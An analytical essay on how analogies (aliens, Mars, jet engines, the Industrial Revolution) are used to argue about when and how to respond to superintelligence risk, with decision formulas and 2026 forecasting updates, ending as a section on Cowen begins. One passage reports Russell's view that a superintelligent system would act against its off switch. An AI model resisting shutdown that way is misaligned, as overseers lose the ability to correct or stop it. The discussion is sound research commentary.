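# Analogies about how to respond to uncertain AI risk

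## What a decision-guiding analogy is and how to test one

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on comparisons. People use some comparisons to describe AI and others to recommend a way of responding to it, and the two are easy to confuse because they often involve the same things, such as aliens. "AI is like an alien mind" is a description, and someone who accepts it will expect AI to reason in unfamiliar ways. "If aliens announced their arrival, we would prepare" is an argument that anyone who has notice of a powerful newcomer should get ready before it arrives. A person could accept that argument while believing that AI thinks much as humans do.

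The sentence about preparing is a decision-guiding analogy, a comparison meant to show how to act or what attitude to take, rather than what AI is like or how it will behave. The familiar or imagined situation (the aliens' announcement) is the source case. The situation the speaker wants to illuminate (AI) is the target case.

The danger in most of these arguments comes from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some researchers believe it would pose an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others think the danger is remote or that the benefits of building superintelligence outweigh it. Superintelligence has no track record from which to estimate the risk, so both sides compare the decision to more familiar choices under uncertainty, such as whether to board a plane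 that might be unsafe or have a risky operation.

### Real cases and invented ones

The philosopher Trudy Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, distinguishes two types of argument by analogy. An inductive analogy uses a real case to support a prediction. People who think that citizens can abolish war, for instance, point out that citizens' movements helped to abolish slavery. The argument works only if slavery really ended, reformers had a large part in ending it, and war resembles slavery in how strongly it resists reform. Historical evidence against any of these claims could defeat the argument.

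An a priori analogy can start from an invented case, and it ends in a decision. Govier's first example is a letter to a Cape Town newspaper about smoking. The writer asked whether any smoker would walk into a restaurant and eat half-chewed food from someone's plate, and complained that smokers still expect others to inhale smoke from their lungs. The argument doesn't depend on anyone ever having eaten such food. Freeman (2013), in *Govier's Distinguishing A Priori from Inductive Arguments by Analogy*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Eating the food means taking in something that has been inside another person's body, and nobody should have to do that. Breathing second-hand smoke also means taking in something from inside another person's body, so, other things being equal, nobody should have to breathe it. Freeman adds "other things being equal" because some further reason, however hard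 to imagine, might override the conclusion.

Such an argument is persuasive because it appeals to consistency. Govier writes in *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation* that if one man gets three years for theft and another gets three months, there must be a relevant difference between them, or the law is treating them unjustly. Similarly, someone who would prepare for the aliens but sees no need to prepare for AI should explain the relevant difference.

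In Govier's general pattern, case A has certain features, case B has the same features, A deserves a certain verdict, and therefore B deserves it too. Case A may be imaginary, so the objection "No aliens have ever written to us" doesn't weaken an argument of this form. But the claim that B has the same features is a factual claim about AI and needs support. "AI is like an alien mind" is weaker as a basis for prediction, because nobody has ever observed an alien mind. It is probably what Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, calls a figurative analogy, which may make an idea clearer without supporting a conclusion.

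Often the speaker does not say which features matter. Govier suggests looking for a third case. Suppose a man with a sandwich board announces that the aliens are coming. He too is warning of a powerful newcomer whose arrival date is uncertain, but no sensible person would prepare. The original story must have had some other feature that supported preparing, presumably a message that other people could check. Anyone who wants to use the comparison therefore needs to show that the warnings about AI are more like the message than like the sandwich board.

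Philosophers disagree about how these arguments work. Govier holds that they go directly from one case to another. Waller holds that they are best understood as deductions that rely on a general principle. Govier objects that the people arguing seldom know the principle, and that a principle broad enough to support the conclusion is often easier to doubt than the conclusion itself. Botting (2017), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, defends Waller's version against several critics and notes that it lets a person restore consistency by changing their mind about the source case. Somebody who says "then I wouldn't prepare for the aliens either" has answered the analogy, but only by giving up their original judgment about the aliens.

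Freeman and Botting also disagree about whether adding cases strengthens an analogy. Freeman thinks extra source cases strengthen only inductive analogies, because an invented case illustrates a connection without adding evidence for it. Botting thinks they strengthen both types. This matters for AI because speakers often combine several cases, such as a plane, an asteroid and an operation. If Freeman is right, several invented cases with the same structure are worth little more than the clearest one alone.

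### Refuting an argument with a parallel one

People also use analogies to compare one argument with another. *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) describes refuting an argument by building a second one that keeps the core of the original, changes the incidental details, and reaches a plainly absurd conclusion. In one of its examples, Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since almost all heroin addicts had begun by smoking marijuana. Heidelberger replied that almost all heroin addicts had also begun by drinking water, so by the same reasoning water leads to heroin and is a dangerous drug.

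The inference from "addicts did this first" to "this leads to addiction" fails for marijuana as it does for water, even though the two differ in nearly every way a doctor would care about. Marijuana may still be dangerous, but Podhoretz would have needed a different argument to show that, such as a comparison of heroin use among people who smoke marijuana and people who do not.

*By Parity of Reasoning* (Woods and Hudak, 1989) gives a general account of analogy along these lines. On this view, an argument from analogy is an argument that two other arguments share an underlying structure and so both succeed or both fail. Suppose a tenant says "I needn't pay for the window, because I didn't mean to break it", and the landlord replies that in that case the guest who accidentally ruined the tenant's rug owes nothing either. The landlord has shown only that the tenant must accept both excuses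 or reject both. A tenant who is willing to excuse the guest can still consistently refuse to pay for the window.

Woods and Hudak think that people turn to this device when direct argument has stalled because each side dismisses the other's premises as irrelevant or question-begging. The analogy gives them a new case on which they may still agree. This fits the AI debate fairly well, since people who disagree about superintelligence can often agree on a case about a plane.

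Their account also gives a rule for judging objections. Any two cases differ somehow, and any difference between source and target is a disanalogy, but it damages the argument only if the argument relies on the feature that differs. (Woods and Hudak use the word only for differences that do damage.) For example, it doesn't matter that the tenant broke a window and the guest ruined a rug, but it would matter a good deal if the tenant had been throwing a ball indoors after a warning and the guest had merely tripped.

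### Refuting an excuse and carrying over a verdict

Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 paper *A Defense of Abortion* contains a famous invented case that philosophers have used for two purposes, one much harder to achieve than the other. A person wakes up in a hospital bed and finds that music lovers have kidnapped them and connected an unconscious violinist to their kidneys. The violinist will die without this help. The director says the person must stay, perhaps for life, because everyone has a right to life and that right outweighs anyone's right to decide what happens to their own body. Thomson expected readers to find this outrageous.

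If they do, the case refutes the general principle that a right to life always outweighs a right to decide about one's own body. The refutation only requires that the violinist be a person with a right to life. Showing that a woman pregnant through rape may have an abortion requires much more. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Thomson's Argument*, unplugging the violinist and ending the pregnancy must be alike in all morally relevant respects. Woods and Hudak consider features that might justify unplugging, including the indefinite duration, the loss of mobility, the invasion of privacy and the threat to the person's livelihood. They conclude that pregnancy generally lacks these features and that the argument fails as it stands. Some of their judgments look hasty (many women would say that pregnancy threatened their income), but they are right to compare these features,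 because the conclusion about abortion, unlike the refutation, depends on them.

Analogies about AI divide in the same way. In the counterexample use, a speaker employs an analogy only to refute a general excuse. If someone says that any danger from AI can wait because it is decades off, they are assuming that all dangers decades off can wait. A single case in which waiting would plainly be foolish, such as an asteroid on course to hit Earth in several decades, refutes that rule. The differences between AI and an asteroid don't matter here, because the rule covers both. The person can retreat to a narrower rule, for instance that distant dangers can wait when nobody yet knows what would help, and the critic then needs a new case that also has this feature. Each case has to match only the features the excuse mentions. A successful counterexample therefore removes only one bad reason for waiting,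 and there may still be good ones.

In the verdict-transfer use, the speaker carries a decision over from source to target, arguing that because we should not board the plane, we should not build the AI. Every feature that could change the decision then has to match, unless the speaker can show that a mismatch strengthens the case for the conclusion. One common-sense guideline in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* is that the weaker an analogy's conclusion, the more plausible the analogy, and "this excuse fails" is a far weaker conclusion than "stop building". The number of similarities settles little by itself, because one difference in what the passengers stand to gain could call for opposite decisions about the plane and the AI project.

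### Two formulas

A little arithmetic shows which features can change a decision. The expected loss from a danger is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Someone neutral about risk cares only about such averages, and so regards a sure loss of $10 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000 as equally bad. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L by an amount d, it lowers the expected loss by d × L. For a person neutral about risk, a precaution that costs C is therefore worth taking when

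d × L > C

Suppose a barge and its cargo are worth $100,000, and a watchman would lower the chance of losing them from 3% to 1%. Then d is 0.02, and it is worth paying up to $2,000 for the watchman. If he would lower the chance only to 2.9%, it is worth paying up to $100. The danger is the same in both cases, so its size alone doesn't justify an expensive precaution.

The example uses a barge because a version of the formula comes from the American judge Learned Hand's opinion in a case about one, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for twenty-one hours, so nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the vessel will break away, how serious the injury would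 be if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if the burden is less than the injury multiplied by the probability.

Hand multiplied by the whole probability, which equals d only when the precaution removes the danger entirely. In the ruling itself, though, he considered what an attendant could have prevented. He saw no reason to think that the attendant could have stopped the barge from breaking loose, and did not hold the attendant's absence against the owner for the collision. But an attendant on board could have called for help from nearby tugs with pumps, so the owner had to bear a share of the damage from the sinking. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* states the modern test so that it accounts for this, comparing the cost of a measure with the expected harm the measure would have avoided.

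Many of the AI analogies concern a venture that one either goes ahead with or refuses. Let the venture bring a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, both compared with holding back, and let p be the probability that it goes badly. The expected benefit is (1 − p) × B and the expected loss is p × L. Going ahead is worth it when the expected benefit is larger, which works out to

p < B / (B + L)

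The value on the right is the break-even probability, at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. With B = 1 and L = 99 it is 1/100, or 1%, because the expected benefit (0.99 × 1) then equals the expected loss (0.01 × 99). The second formula follows from the first if holding back removes the danger completely, since d then equals p and the cost of holding back is the expected benefit forgone, (1 − p) × B.

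Doctors can use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In the threshold model of medical decisions, a physician should treat once the probability of illness passes 1/(1 + B/H), where B is now the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Treatment is the precaution here, so the harm of needless treatment corresponds to the benefit that a cautious person gives up. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates how much the threshold can vary. Clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

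Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the model on 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, using written cases of lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the model predicts. A version of the model that combined calculation with intuition and regret matched their choices better than calculation alone. So the formula is a reasonable first approximation to how careful people decide, but sensible people can be expected to depart from it sometimes.

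The second formula also shows why a verdict on one venture is hard to transfer to another. Two ventures might each have a 10% chance of going badly and a benefit of 1 if they go well. If the first would lose 99 when it goes badly, its break-even probability is 1%, so it is clearly not worth the risk. The second is worth the risk if it would lose only 5, because its break-even probability is then about 17%. Comparing only the probabilities of failure would miss this difference.

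### What to ask of each case

A harbour master can estimate the probability that a barge will break loose by counting how many did last winter. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the p in the formula is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. People can argue about whether a credence is reasonable, but they can't get one from an invented source case. When a storyteller stipulates that a plane has a certain chance of crashing, the listener learns what to do *if* the chance is that high, but learns nothing about how high the chance is for AI.

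One test of an analogy is to compare what precaution requires in the source and the target, starting with money and effort. These burdens can differ enormously. Stepping back from the door of a plane, for example, takes a few seconds, while a watchman must be paid. Hand saw that the burden of keeping a watchman goes beyond wages, remarking that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

The cost of precaution is everything that someone gives up by acting against a risk, and the larger part may be benefits that arrive late or never arrive. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* counts opportunity costs among the costs of a medical action, and the same accounting applies to caution about AI. A story in which the refused venture was pointless sets B close to zero, and then almost any risk is too much. It also matters whether refusal loses the benefit or postpones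 it, and for whom. If a cure comes ten years late, a healthy child can still benefit from it, but a patient who dies in the meantime cannot.

An analogy should match the real decision in who controls the outcome. A passenger who refuses to board eliminates their own risk of dying in that crash. If a company stops building AI, its rivals may carry on, in which case d is small however large the danger. The break-even probability also changes. If holding back still leaves a probability q of the same loss, going ahead is worth it whenever the overall probability of loss is below (B + q × L)/(B + L). With B = 1 and L = 99 as before, and a 10% chance of disaster even if one holds back, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10.9%. For a government that could stop everyone at once, it would stay at 1%.

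Finally, who bears the loss, and who bears the cost of avoiding it? Both formulas add up gains and losses as if they all fell on one person. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* objects to this and proposes that courts compare people in pairs, starting with whoever bears the highest burden and whoever faces the highest expected loss. The two methods can disagree about a precaution that costs one person $900 and spares a thousand people an expected loss of $1 each. The precaution is justified if one compares the totals, but not if one compares the $900 with the largest single loss of $1. A similar problem arises when a bystander shares in the loss from a venture but gets none of the benefit. For the bystander, B is zero, so the break-even probability is zero and any chance of disaster makes the venture a bad bargain.

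## The message from aliens and overpopulation on Mars

Many people think the dangers of superintelligence are too far off to work on now, though they do not deny that it could be dangerous one day. Two comparisons often come up in this dispute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, tells a story in which aliens announce that they are coming and humanity does nothing. Andrew Ng, who built AI systems at Google and then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, says that worrying about hostile AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

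### How the alien story developed

The earliest published version seems to be a Huffington Post article that Russell wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in April 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues (2014) imagined a superior civilisation sending a text message that said "We'll arrive in a few decades". People probably wouldn't just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, the four wrote, but this was more or less what was happening with AI. They also complained that little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* carried nearly the same text on 1 May.

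Russell later turned the message into an exchange of emails. In his slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a "Superior Alien Civilization" with an address at Sirius warns that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The United Nations replies automatically that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. In June 2015, *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reported that Russell had given a public lecture in Cambridge under the same title as the slides. The range of dates is a useful addition because it lets readers ask how long the preparations would take.

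The emails reappear in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on one of the book's chapters, explains the principle behind the story, using an asteroid instead of aliens. The right time to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long people will need to prepare and carry out a solution.

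Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the story in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to answer people who propose to start preparing only once some event shows that AI as capable as humans is near. He credits the story to Russell. In his version, the aliens will land in thirty years and astronomers can see their ship, which makes the arrival more certain than an email would. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who says nothing can be done until the aliens are closer should have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to start. If they have no schedule, he suspects that they are procrastinating and have not looked very hard for things to do today. He adds that they should be more worried than they seem, since having no way to prepare is worse news than having one.

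Yudkowsky also doubts that the awaited event would make people act. He cites a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, this happens because people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, and he thinks there will be no equivalent signal for AI.

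Even a perfectly rational forecaster can wait too long to act. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. At the start they should expect to need 20 rolls. After 50 failures they should still expect to need 20 more, even if the next roll will be a 1. If AI depended on a breakthrough like this, a person who planned to start work when the expected wait fell to ten years would never start. Forecasts have shortened as AI systems improved, so the die exaggerates the difficulty, but a sudden advance could still come before someone following such a rule had started work.

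### What the message refutes

Russell's story is a counterexample, in the sense of the previous section, to the excuse that a danger needs no action now because it is decades away. The same reasoning would justify ignoring the aliens, which almost nobody would accept. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* praises Russell for this kind of reply and calls the technique "proving too much". Heidelberger used the same technique in the reply about heroin addicts and water.

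Some people did dismiss AI risk because superintelligence seemed far off. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI researchers and found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They added that the same logic would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

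Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Facebook for years, wrote in early 2016 that any risk of an AI apocalypse was at least a few decades away. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016), a former director of MIRI, answered that this was probably right. He said that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had been saying so all along, and that LeCun wrote as though he were disagreeing with someone. The two sides could therefore agree on the timing and still disagree about what to do.

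The story doesn't address other reasons for inaction. The message in it is genuine, so the story can't persuade someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming at all. It also depends on the assumption that humanity could do something useful with the time. Someone who has looked for useful projects and found none has a different excuse. Yudkowsky's demand for a schedule is a fair challenge to that person, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

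The story also leaves open how much to do. Humanity could respond to the aliens by mobilising the world's armies or by appointing a committee of six. Russell ends his chapter on the debate by quoting a joke from Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, about how small the practical gap between sceptics and believers can be. In the joke, both sides think that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary aspects of the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but the sceptics stress the second point and the believers stress the first.

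### Mars and the jet engine

Ng's remark is better in its original form than in the form that became famous. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* preserves the original, from an interview in early 2015. Ng said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, he said, people may have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off, so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

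A year later, at a conference in San Francisco, Ng gave only the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying that worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", which is nearly the excuse that the alien analogy refutes. Ng's original argument is harder to answer, because he favored waiting on the grounds that he saw no productive work to do, and mentioned how far off the problem was only to explain why.

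LeCun gives the same reason with a different analogy. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that people were anxious because they could not imagine how a technology that did not yet exist could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports the remark, along with LeCun's observation that turbojets eventually became "incredibly reliable and safe". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* reproduces a slide in which he changes the date to 1920 and adds that AI will become safe through repeated refinement, as cars and aeroplanes did.

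The Mars analogy can support a strong case for delaying work on AI risk. If a government had set up a committee on jet engine safety in 1920, its members would have known about propellers and pistons, so they would probably have studied how those fail. They would have had no jet engine to test. A month at a test bench in 1950 would have taught them more than years of thought in 1920, and in the meantime they could have made the aeroplanes of 1920 less deadly. Ng likewise saw a more pressing problem, which was that AI would displace workers faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers. Money for research can also be invested until it is needed. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $4.3 million in thirty years, so later researchers would have more to spend and a better idea of what to spend it on.

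LeCun gives his fullest version of the argument in the interview TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where it depends on technology becoming safe through gradual refinement. He says that people who fear losing control of a superintelligent system the moment they turn it on are imagining something like building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 without tests and sending it across the ocean with a thousand people aboard. He says that nobody would be so stupid, and that airliners became safe through decades of fine tuning. TIME's editors added a note there that this trial and error had cost thousands of passengers their lives.

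Those deaths were terrible, but people could still learn from them. Investigators could examine the wreckage, and other aircraft flew with better parts. Dafoe and Russell fear that deploying something more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives could be irreversible, leaving nobody to investigate. LeCun disagrees. He told his Paris audience that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people won't build it if they realise it isn't safe. Russell thinks a superintelligent system would foresee the switch and take steps against it. The comparison with jets therefore works only if AI's early failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from, and we can't tell from the history of aviation whether they will be.

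LeCun's own conduct also weakens the claim that safety work has to wait until the machine exists. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make such systems safe, and he proposed building in objectives that prevent a system from producing any output that breaks its guardrails. He considered designing the guardrails "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". If his method works, it is useful safety work done before the invention. Critics who think it is wrong can also do useful work now by looking for the flaw.

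### Moving to Mars with nothing to breathe

Russell replies directly to Ng that the Mars comparison is inaccurate. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars seems silly partly because it is so unlikely that anyone would try to move billions of people there, whereas AI companies and researchers are already putting huge resources into building more capable systems. Russell thinks a better comparison is a plan to settle all of humanity on Mars without asking where the settlers would get air, water or food.

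The change matters because overpopulation would build up over generations in a successful colony, so the colonists would have time to notice it and respond. But they would need air on the first day. Settlers who landed without it would discover the mistake too late to correct it, so somebody has to solve the problem before launch. If the danger from superintelligence is like the missing air, people can't wait until superintelligence arrives to work out how to deal with it.

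This still doesn't show when the work has to start. Someone planning a Mars mission for the year 2400 could sensibly leave the air supply to later engineers. Russell's version supports the slightly weaker claim that work on the air supply should keep pace with work on the rockets. Ng could accept that but deny that anyone was building rockets. In the 2015 interview he said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas, and that he saw no realistic path from current software to software that turned evil. The two men therefore disagreed mostly about how closely the AI of the time was related to the dangerous kind, a factual question on which neither Mars analogy provides evidence.

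### When waiting wins

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the good arguments for waiting from the bad ones. Let T be the number of years until the danger arrives and S the number of years a solution takes. Someone who starts after w years finishes in year w + S, and they are in time if

w + S ≤ T

The latest safe start is therefore T − S years from now. If the aliens arrive in 40 years and a defence takes 15, humanity can wait 25 years and still be ready. If the defence takes 45 years, it is already too late to finish in time. Ng is right about Mars because T is several centuries and S is presumably a few decades at most.

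The formula understates the case for waiting because it treats S as fixed. LeCun's point is that S shrinks as people learn about the technology. Suppose a solution would take 25 years if work began today, including time spent on the wrong problems. In ten years, researchers will be able to study early versions of the machine, and the remaining work might take only 12 years, or it might take 20.

| Danger arrives in | Start now, 25 years of work | Wait 10 years, then 12 years of work | Wait 10 years, then 20 years of work |
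|---|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 15 years to spare | 18 years to spare | 10 years to spare |
| Year 28 | 3 years to spare | 6 years to spare | 2 years late |
| Year 23 | 2 years late | 1 year to spare | 7 years late |

Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if it saves more years of work than the wait itself takes. A ten-year wait that saves 13 years of work is worthwhile on any of these dates, and if the danger arrives in year 23, it is the only way to finish in time. A ten-year wait that saves only five years of work is worthwhile if the danger arrives in year 40, because the solution takes less work and is still ready in time. If the danger arrives in year 28, the same wait is disastrous because the solution comes too late.

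In real life nobody knows which row or column they are in. Suppose that years 28 and 40 are equally likely and that waiting would save only five years of work, at $1 billion a year. Waiting then saves $5 billion but raises the probability of being late by 50 percentage points. By the expected-loss formula from the previous section, waiting is worthwhile only if being late would cost less than $10 billion, which is clearly not the case for a danger anywhere near the size of human extinction.

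When the stakes are high, the better course is the one more likely to finish the work in time, and that is not always to start early. If waiting would cut the work from 25 years to 12, someone who cared only about survival should wait. The sceptics' argument is therefore serious even for someone who thinks the danger is enormous, and its strength depends on how much people would learn by waiting.

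In practice, much of the work can be divided into slow tasks that need no machine and tasks that need one, and it makes sense to begin with the first kind and leave the second for later. The committee of 1920, for example, could have worked out how to investigate crashes, though it could not have designed a safe turbine blade. Russell's slides list some reasons to begin early that have little to do with technical knowledge. Researchers need time to agree on standards and concepts, and governments need even longer to enact global regulation, if it turns out to be necessary. Commercial and military momentum will only increase in the meantime, so S may grow with every year these tasks are delayed.

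Waiting produces knowledge only if someone tests the early machines, and they will do that better if they have thought beforehand about what to look for. A few people who start now can therefore make S smaller for the many who start later. This is a reason to do some work early even when most of it should wait. Alexander's joke about the couple of bright people puts both sides in roughly this position.

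### The dawn of the Industrial Revolution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case for waiting in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In the central passage, which Paul Ohm quotes in a June 2026 review for Jotwell, they write that people at the start of the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society and made some preparations, but that it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers". They favour planning one stage ahead, but not two or three.

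Narayanan and Kapoor believe that later stages will come slowly. They distinguish the invention of a technology from its innovation into useful tools and from the diffusion of those tools through society. In Ohm's example, a new language model is the invention. A company then uses it to improve a legal research tool, and law firms have to be persuaded to adopt the tool. Because much of this depends on people and institutions that change at their own speed, Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be in a better position to prepare for superintelligence if and when it comes.

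Ohm takes this to mean that safety laws against future catastrophes would solve the wrong problems, and gives as an example the 2024 frontier AI bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also support more funding for research on AI risks and systems for early warning, so their position is not equivalent to sending the aliens an out-of-office reply.

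The comparison is convincing about electricity, since a mill owner in 1780 could not have written sensible rules for power stations. But that ignorance was harmless because about fifty years passed between Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction in 1831 and the first public power stations in the early 1880s. People had time to learn what electricity did before they had to live with it. Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume a similar interval for AI. They say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Readers who think a fast takeoff is likely therefore have no reason to accept their conclusion.

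Their example also shows that people can sometimes prepare without knowing the details. A government in 1780 could not have drafted wiring regulations, but it could have set up a factory inspectorate, which would have been useful whatever powered the machines.

### When the date is a year or two away

All these arguments date from a time when most people on both sides thought superintelligent machines were decades away. If the message in Russell's analogy had arrived in 2014, the aliens would follow between 2044 and 2064. Russell also wrote in a *Scientific American* article that there were "probably decades in which to plan" for superintelligent machines. Some forecasters now expect them much sooner.

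The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its estimates have changed considerably. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter.

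The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The November update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

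Their main evidence is an estimate by the AI evaluator METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Under their most aggressive model in August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

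The model failed so badly in August that it is hard to have much confidence in it in November. METR also would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. But the model's August forecast was too low, and the forecasts don't rest on that model alone. Simple extrapolations of different trends mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Even someone who distrusts the exact year may find it hard to return to a confident estimate of several decades.

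The alien story was meant to counter the excuse that the danger is far off, which nobody who accepts these dates can use. Russell's principle about lead time still applies, but now even starting today may be too late. If a solution takes five years and the danger is one year away, humanity will be four years late. The only remedies are to find a faster solution or to delay the danger, and delay is at least conceivable with AI because people are building it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

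The alien story can't support the demand for a pause. It was an argument for preparing, and preparing for aliens wouldn't deprive humanity of anything they might bring. A pause would delay the benefits of AI, and it would have to bind competitors too. Russell says in his slides, shortly after the out-of-office reply, that the goal is not to stop AI research. People who want a pause may have good arguments, but those arguments need to address its downsides and who could enforce it.

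Ng's comparison is weaker. His "hundreds of years" is far from any of these forecasts. His more interesting claim, that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively, has weakened because the technology now exists and researchers can study it, a reason he would probably accept. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* concedes that if all progress in AI had stopped early on, safety researchers might have been stuck searching in the wrong place with no feedback, but adds that "the world is different now". The advice to wait until there is something to study therefore now supports starting work on the problem.

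LeCun could resist this by pointing to his claim in the TIME interview that large language models are an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. If he were right, studying them would be like studying propellers in 1920. The METR estimate counts heavily against his claim, since Anthropic's language models now appear to be speeding up the development of their successors. If language models do lead to truly intelligent machines, then the equivalent of the jet engine already exists and researchers can test it.

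If the newer forecasts are right, there won't be time for the repeated refinement LeCun relies on. Suppose that one round of building a system, seeing it fail and fixing it takes two years. Thirty years would allow fifteen rounds. But if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the middle of 2027 and AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year, there is no time for even one. Anyone who relies on repeated refinement to make AI safe, as engineers did with airliners, therefore has a reason to want progress slow enough to allow it. LeCun's point that nobody should put a thousand passengers in an untested jet still holds.

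Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a superhuman AI researcher would not transform society quickly, because hospitals, courts and factories would still adopt AI slowly. They may well be right about the economic effects. But the danger that Lifland and colleagues have in mind could arise before other organizations adopt the technology, inside a single company, if it used a misaligned AI researcher to design more powerful systems.

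Someone who finds the new forecasts overconfident still has to plan for the possibility that they are right. Suppose they think there is a 25% chance of arrival in two years and otherwise expect it in thirty. A six-month safety test is useful in either case, so it should come first. A twenty-year research programme would be useless if the early date is right, but there is a 75% chance that it isn't, so cancelling it would be as much of a mistake as putting off the test.

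## The alien starship and the argument from ignorance

Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence will arrive in two years or in thirty can still plan for both. The economist Tyler Cowen took a more radical position in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that nobody can foresee anything useful about where AI will lead, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander answered with a story about an alien starship.

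### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, began by telling American readers that nearly all of them had lived in a bubble. American power had kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology had upset their lives. He thought AI was about to upset their lives, and their safety was also looking less certain.

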